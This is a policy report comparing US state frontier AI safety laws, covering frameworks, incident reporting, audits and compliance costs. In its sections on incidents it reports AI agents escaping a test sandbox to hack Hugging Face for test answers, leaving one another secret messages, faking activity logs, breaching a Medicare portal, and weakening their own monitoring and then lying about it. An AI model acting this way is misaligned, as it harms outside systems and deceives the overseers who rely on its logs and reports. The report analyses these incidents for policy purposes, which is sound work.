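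New York requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework on the same ten topics as California. The wording differs slightly, though Morrison Foerster calls the two states' frameworks identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework that covered outside testing in one vague sentence would therefore be easier to challenge in New York. The transparency report has the same contents in both states, and a system card can serve as the report in either.

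The general deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer can correct the report later. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, as in California.

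If the hypothetical company described earlier discovers on October 4, 2027 that its model has been deceiving it, the company would have until October 19 to report to California but only until October 7 to report to New York. If its engineers already had good reason to believe this on October 1, the New York deadline may be October 4. New York copied California's list of incidents, so its deadline also does not apply to a theft of model weights in which nobody gets hurt.

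The reports go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state.

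The New York office's power to write rules is the largest difference from California, where only the Legislature can change what developers must disclose. The office can adopt regulations to implement the act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The act's examples all involve providing information, such as describing what happened after an incident or submitting frameworks directly to the office. So the office would have trouble using this power to set a safety standard for models or to regulate their answers, but it could require many more disclosures without another vote in the legislature.

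New York also requires large frontier developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, they must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners. A private company must list every owner with at least 5% of it, and a publicly traded company only those with at least 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model changes hands.

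The filing requirement resembles a licence because developers cannot lawfully operate without a statement. But the statement contains nothing about safety, and the act gives the office no grounds to reject a developer whose models are dangerous. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. Only the Attorney General can sue over more serious violations, such as failing to report an incident or follow a framework.

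### The Illinois law and its audit

The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

Much of the Illinois law combines provisions from New York's and California's. It has New York's 72-hour deadline, registration duty and higher penalties, and California's protection for whistleblowers on safety teams. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower statute to explicitly bar employers from retaliating against any employee, including an engineer outside the safety team, who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith. The state's emergency management agency oversees the act, which, unlike New York's law, does not let the agency add reporting duties.

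A new provision requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year, starting January 1, 2028, to audit its compliance. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. For example, if its revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies on January 1, 2029, and its duty begins on April 1. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first public reports could come well after the duty begins.

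The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors every few years or limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Either rule would make it easier for auditors to report bad news. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify possible auditors before 2028.

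Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section that covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so much of the audit will compare the company's conduct with its promises. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, standards of this kind govern how auditors gather evidence and stay independent. They do not specify how safe an AI model should be, and neither does the act.

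Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. But the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether staff followed that process.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published. It can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

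The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law, explain the reasons for them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, so the Attorney General would need some other legal power to see the redacted material.

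### Why an audit goes further than a developer's own account

Under the California and New York laws, the same company makes safety commitments, acts on them and reports on whether it kept them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from developer-created documents and self-reported compliance to independent verification.

Suppose a framework requires a senior safety officer to review biological weapons test results before any release, and the transparency report says this happened. A reader can see that the two documents agree, but an auditor can ask for the test results and the officer's approval, and may find that the officer signed three days after the release or signed a summary that left out the worst result. An outside group, such as the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law with GPT-5.3-Codex,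 generally has only public documents.

The Illinois auditor will also read redacted passages to check whether the company's stated reasons for removing them are honest. Nobody outside the company routinely does this in California.

An audit helps much less when the framework itself is weak. If a company has promised to use outside testers only "where appropriate", the auditor may have nothing to report even if the company never used them. A clean audit will therefore mean that a company kept its promises, and readers will still have to check what it promised. Audits could also give companies another reason to promise little.

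California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the registry must exist by January 1, 2029, and that from then on only registered people may carry out the audits it covers. The registry covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

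An accounting or testing firm that audits a developer for Illinois may therefore need to register in California if the developer also wants it to examine compliance with SB 53. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and its companion, SB 813, because it expected a California-specific auditing regime to fragment regulation further. OpenAI supported both bills.

### The three laws compared

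The entries below follow the enacted statutes. "Large" means a large frontier developer.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research exempt | Same thresholds |
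| Published documents | Framework (large); transparency report | Framework "in detail" (large); transparency report | Framework (large); transparency report, with machine-readable risk summaries (large); audit summary and redacted audit report (large) |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
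| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year (large) |
| State registration | None | Every two years (large) | Every year (large) |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, writes rules and can fine unregistered developers | Attorney General; emergency management agency receives reports and can fine unregistered developers |
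| Maximum penalty (large) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

### Is this a patchwork?

Lawyers have described the three statutes in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, wrote that Illinois added to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws substantially harmonized and "a de facto national compliance standard", and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described them as essentially a national framework.

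A developer can use the same published documents in all three states. It can write one framework, if it is detailed enough for New York, and post it once. One system card can serve as the transparency report in each state if the risk summaries are also in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires. The confidential summaries of risk from internal use cover the same subject in all three states, so the developer can write one and send it to three offices.

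Incident reports need a little more coordination. The definitions match, and the short account required on California's form would include everything required by the other two states. The company would have to send it to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new office, and Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General. A company that filed all the reports within 72 hours would also meet California's deadline.

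Some work is specific to one or two states:

- the audit, which only Illinois requires;
- registration and fees in New York and Illinois, where the two statements ask for almost the same information but expire at different times;
- whistleblower notices and reporting channels in California and Illinois.

These duties don't conflict, so a developer never has to break one state's law to obey another's, which is the most serious problem a patchwork of state laws can cause. A developer can follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere, and only the audit makes that substantially more demanding than following California's law.

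Although the wording is identical, the three attorneys general can interpret "materially false or misleading" differently, and a company that breaks its framework could face a separate penalty in each state. Once the Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, combined penalties across the three states could reach $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one.

The laws could also diverge. New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, and the California government's November recommendations would introduce safety standards that neither of the other states has. All three laws contain a federal-equivalence clause, but according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), it covers only incident reporting in California and New York and more of the law in Illinois. The argument that these laws form a patchwork therefore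 depends mainly on what the states may do next.

### Connecticut's narrower law

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October survey of state frontier laws by the think tank AEI, covers only California, New York and Illinois. Connecticut has also had a frontier law since October 1, 2026, but a much smaller one. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) explains that SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Large frontier developers must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027.

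Connecticut does not require developers to publish a framework or a transparency report, so its law gives the public no new information about a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out a model evading the control of its developer or user, which the other three states include. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

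## What have the laws revealed so far, and what do they miss?

Only SB 53 can be assessed so far, because the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027. In its first year, developers wrote new compliance documents, and a watchdog group used them to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. Incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services (OES) has until January 1, 2027 to deliver its first aggregated figures, so the public does not yet know how many reports developers have filed.

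At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the news site Mission Local.

### What developers published

Most of the largest developers already had safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted twelve developers that published one after the 2024 Seoul summit, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Companies then began writing a second kind of document with regulators in mind. Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, alongside its Preparedness Framework.

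OpenAI's new document covers at least one danger that its older Preparedness Framework apparently does not. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. According to the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

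Having two safety policies makes it harder to tell which of OpenAI's promises are legally enforceable. OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The newer document also contains its own commitments, though a reader could take OpenAI's statement to mean that it only describes the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes.

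System cards continued to appear with major releases, including OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI published system cards before any law required them, so SB 53 cannot be the only reason for these disclosures.

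Some companies have kept poor records of their revisions. Anthropic's compliance framework lists changes across four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can check the list against them. Zhu also found that companies had replaced nine files without giving the new text a new version label or address. Two of the replacements materially changed the company's commitments.

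xAI explained none of the four revisions that Zhu traced. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Because SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes publicly, xAI's silence could be a violation, if the document is the company's framework under the law and the changes are material in the statute's sense. Zhu does not accuse xAI of one, and points out that the statute leaves "material modification" undefined.

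### Revisions that companies did not announce

Researchers had begun grading the frameworks before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argued that when one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, it weakens other companies' claims that such commitments are impractical. According to Zhu, the most thorough assessment so far scored twelve providers against 65 criteria. Such scores become out of date when a company rewrites its framework.

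Zhu instead measured how commitments changed between versions, examining 710 commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu called a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of the revision would learn about it.

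Companies had published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, which together contained 392 material changes. Their explanations fully identified 36% of the changes. For another 34%, the companies named the commitment or its general type but did not explain what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 30%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If the 173 new commitments are included, that share falls to a little under half of all material changes. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

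Some of the changes replaced wording an outsider could check with vaguer wording. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research and development compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised version refers only to "historical rates" and drops the example of a doubling, though the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". An auditor could have tested for a doubling but would have trouble showing that a company had crossed the new threshold.

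SB 53 has not clearly made companies' explanations of their revisions more complete. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of the changes in the three explained revisions from before 2026, and 67% in the five from after the law took effect. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu blames the statute for requiring a justification, which explains why a framework changed but doesn't have to list what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

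The exact percentages deserve some caution. Zhu designed the coding rules and was the only human to apply them. Anthropic's Claude models did the first pass and the reliability checks, which is awkward because the study grades Anthropic. The models' labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, although on a sample of 50 commitments the totals differed by only a few percentage points. The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them held up better.

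### Do binding frameworks lead companies to promise less?

Anthropic is the obvious test of whether SB 53's penalties for companies that break their own safety frameworks make them promise less. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its commitments to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

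Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the world may end up no safer. It explained this decision at length, but according to Zhu it was less forthcoming about the rest of the revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 existing commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Its announcement did not mention 27 of these 86 changes, including the end of a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

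There are good reasons to doubt that legal liability made Anthropic more cautious, although the timing fits. Companies were already weakening their frameworks before the law took effect. Such changes made up 78% of the material changes to existing commitments before that date and 72% since. Competition is another possible explanation, and it would affect every developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

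Also, the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be the binding document. By then Anthropic had a separate compliance framework, whose wording on updates closely follows SB 53's. If the law enforces that framework, removing a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy may have done little to reduce the company's liability. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, which would have made them easier to enforce.

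Other revisions also suggest that the law has not made companies promise as little as possible. OpenAI added an assessment for loss of control to the document it wrote for regulators. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more of the existing ones than it weakened, although a long list of commitments can still be weak.

So far, there is little evidence that SB 53 makes companies promise less. The law may be encouraging them to keep ambitious voluntary policies separate from the documents they treat as legally binding. Doing so would only partly protect them, because the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

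### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The watchdog group The Midas Project made the February 2026 accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. They disagreed partly about what the rules meant. According to Fortune, the group thought OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity in the rules before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

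The group's second complaint, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI had written in May that it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the next three major releases, and no section matching any of the four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year, and stressed the missing assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to the findings it publishes in its system cards and safety frameworks.

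OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but its transparency reports must summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework. It seems to have broken its framework if it did not do the assessments, and may have published an incomplete transparency report if it did. Its best defence is probably that its tests under the Preparedness Framework satisfy both duties. This defence is more plausible for cyberattacks, which OpenAI did assess, than for loss of control.

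California Attorney General Rob Bonta has so far concentrated on the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

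California Attorney General Bonta's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. The complaint's caption cites laws other than SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter to the case because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes.

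Neither of the Midas Project's complaints appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. The law's requirement that developers follow their frameworks therefore remains untested in court, and nobody knows how precise a promise must be for a judge to enforce it.

### Incidents that fall outside the law

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a test environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

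Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that did not occur here, so the attack counts as one only if it met the definition of the fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the elements of that definition separately: the deception must be meant to subvert the developer's controls, occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and materially increase catastrophic risk.

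The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED reported. KQED said it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment. As Arnold and Llerena noted, nothing public suggested that it was meant to elicit an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply.

In July, no public information showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

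This evidence came after the state announced its view on August 10, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Faked logs look much more like an attempt to deceive a developer than anything publicly known at that time. Arnold and Llerena thought the risk element would be the hardest to satisfy because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The state's conclusion is still defensible on that ground, though weaker than it was in August.

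OpenAI disclosed two further kinds of incident that test the definition. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

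| Element | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal breach | Weakened monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage (enough for the three kinds that require harm) | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Deception of the developer | Probable: agents faked parts of their logs | No public sign | One agent made a false denial; no public sign in the other case |
| Purpose of subverting controls or monitoring | Probable | No public sign | Unclear: the denial came after the agent had weakened the monitoring |
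| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably | Unclear | Probably, since the agents had routine instructions |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputable |

OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare breach to California, because the breach affected a government's computer system and apparently involved no deception of OpenAI. Any deception of the Australian government would not have counted. SB 53 also does not require developers to notify the organisations their models attack, so it would not have shortened Australia's wait.

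The case with the false denial fits the definition best. A model that weakens the system monitoring it and then lies about doing so seems close to what legislators had in mind. But OpenAI could argue that the agent did not use deception to weaken the monitoring, since it lied only afterwards. OpenAI also said that the behaviour in both cases could be "benign" over-persistence, although the company had no satisfying explanation.

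Oddly, a developer may not have to report an agent that openly breaks into a foreign government's computers, but may have to report one that lies about a change to its own monitoring. The second incident might be a better warning of a future catastrophe, but a government would presumably want to know about both.

Arnold and Llerena see a deeper flaw in the definition. The law requires a report only if a model deceived its developer or the risk has increased, but officials often need the report to find out whether either is true. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. They would also let regulators refine the rules as they learn more.

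An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. The state has reason to limit reporting, since a small office might miss important failures if developers had to report every minor one. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the first notice short and allowing more time for less urgent events. But a broader definition of a reportable incident would not be enough by itself, because the law requires little more than a date and a brief description. Those would not show how secure the test environment was or how long the company took to notice the breach.

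Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The public has learned about these incidents without depending on reports under SB 53. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and announced it before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Reuters revealed that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website in May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

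### Can anyone check what a company writes?

A company's reports may be wrong even when it publishes them on time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledged that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider could check its account of their capabilities, uses and safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation had the same worry about SB 53 as a whole.

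The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside researchers depend on the company's permission. OpenAI chose to let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and they learned a great deal about how its agents behaved. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, the published findings cover the agents' behavior much more fully than OpenAI's management of them.

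Defenders of disclosure have two replies. The first is that a company that lies takes a legal risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* concluded that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim proves false. SB 53 penalizes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and other laws may too. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims.

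This threat works only if someone eventually discovers the truth. The Attorney General can demand internal records, but he needs a reason to look, and his allegation of stonewalling suggests the process can be slow. A company that ran a weak test and honestly reported a reassuring result might not have made a false statement.

The other reply is that outsiders can compare a company's promises with its conduct. The Midas Project did this in September, using only public documents. It succeeded because OpenAI had made a specific promise and readers could see that something was missing from the system cards. The same method would have failed if OpenAI had published a tier for loss of control that was too low. Zhu adds that an auditor who looks only at the current version of a framework will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard.

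Together, the replies show that disclosure can expose missing documents and broken promises and make lying riskier, but not that it can reveal whether a company's safety tests were any good. Someone with access to the company would have to check the tests, and the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will cover only part of that work.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, studied how California should implement SB 53. Ziosi and twelve co-authors, led by Scott Singer, published the results in November 2026. They describe the law as a way to ease the choice between acting too early and too late. Its "trust but verify" approach relies on government bodies to check what companies disclose.

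Much of the study is advice on how to make that checking work. It identifies several early decisions that will shape the system for years, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Zhu's results suggest that the level of detail matters a great deal, because officials can verify little in a vague framework.

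The study concludes that SB 53 is a "critical first step" but should not be the last. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. These priorities are sensible after the events of 2026, and they suggest that the verification part of "trust but verify" is still unfinished.

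Several of the study's contributors have worked on both sides of this relationship, so they know the system well but are not detached judges of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the group whose 2025 report inspired SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Another author has joined OES, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). California's November proposals included independent monitors for the laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Monitors with access to test results and internal records could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, but the state would need new legal authority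 to require companies to admit them.

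## How much do disclosure rules burden developers?

California may soon require more of frontier developers, but critics already consider the existing disclosure laws too burdensome. They say that the documents are expensive to write, that differing state rules multiply the expense, that disclosure exposes trade secrets and security weaknesses, and that the laws slow releases or keep new companies out of the market. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a report that takes a lawyer only a week to write could still reveal a valuable secret.

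There is little measured evidence of how much disclosure rules burden developers. No developer appears to have published what it spent complying with SB 53 in the law's first year, so the available figures are estimates, and most concern other rules.

### How many companies the laws cover

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, and the same article wrongly says that no existing model had crossed the computing threshold. xAI's Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). By October 2025, outside analysts thought a few models had crossed it, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). New York and Illinois use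 the same thresholds, so their laws should cover roughly the same companies.

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a large developer by computing power alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

The governor's working group had advised against thresholds of this kind. It said that small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and that a revenue test might cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) quoted this advice in a joint letter in September 2025. They wanted the law to focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size.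 That would have extended the heaviest duties to smaller companies, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that AI laws hurt startups.

More developers will cross the computing threshold as training gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. One company can release several of these models, and the number of companies that also have $500 million in revenue will probably grow much more slowly.

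### The cost of writing the documents

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers costs to public bodies, such as the Labor Commissioner's cost of enforcing the whistleblower rules, so it cannot be used to estimate what developers would pay.

The closest official estimate comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required quarterly reports from owners of very large computing clusters and from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 53's, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* reports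 that the bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this by 15 companies to get 333 hours each. Dividing it by five companies would have given 1,000 hours each.

TechNet, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. An executive at a payments company estimated that the rule could cost a business between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Official estimates of paperwork are often unreliable and can err in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal review in which one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

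Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the first year of the federal rule. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart later used a similar method on New York's law, in AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours, or roughly the work of one full-time employee. That estimate was for the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, before legislators removed several duties.

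The table converts these hours into money at $395 an hour, the market rate for a front-end engineer and the highest hourly rate in Rinehart's analysis.

| Estimate | Hours per company, first year | Cost at $395 an hour | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule, official estimate shared by 15 companies | 333 | $132,000 | 0.03% |
| Federal rule, chatbots | 280 to 1,140 | $111,000 to $450,000 | 0.02% to 0.09% |
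| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, chatbots | 1,070 to 2,810 | $423,000 to $1.11 million | 0.08% to 0.22% |

Even the highest estimate is small for a company just large enough to be subject to the full requirements. The chatbot estimates deserve little weight because they were made without records of what companies spent and differed by a factor of four for the same rule. But the true cost could be several times the highest estimate and still be about 1% of such a company's revenue.

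These estimates probably leave out the safety testing itself. A serious test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs specialists, and it could easily cost more than the report that summarises it. SB 53 does not prescribe any tests, so a test counts as a cost of the law only if the developer would not have run it otherwise. Nobody has measured how many tests meet that condition.

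Developers will also have to pay for legal work, because lawyers will want to check each promise in a binding framework. The cost will depend too on how detailed a framework California expects, which Ziosi and co-authors treat as something the state has yet to decide. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit, and none of these estimates includes the fee.

### What the companies already do

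Most of the covered companies were writing safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them. Anthropic told California legislators in September 2025 that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. For these companies, the law adds only the cost of what they do differently because of it.

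*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, examines this overlap more systematically, comparing six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. The state bills that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice, while bills that went further, such as SB 1047, failed.

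Developers that sell in Europe must also follow the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls these the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two together. The EU rules presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk, although a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. They also cover some risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

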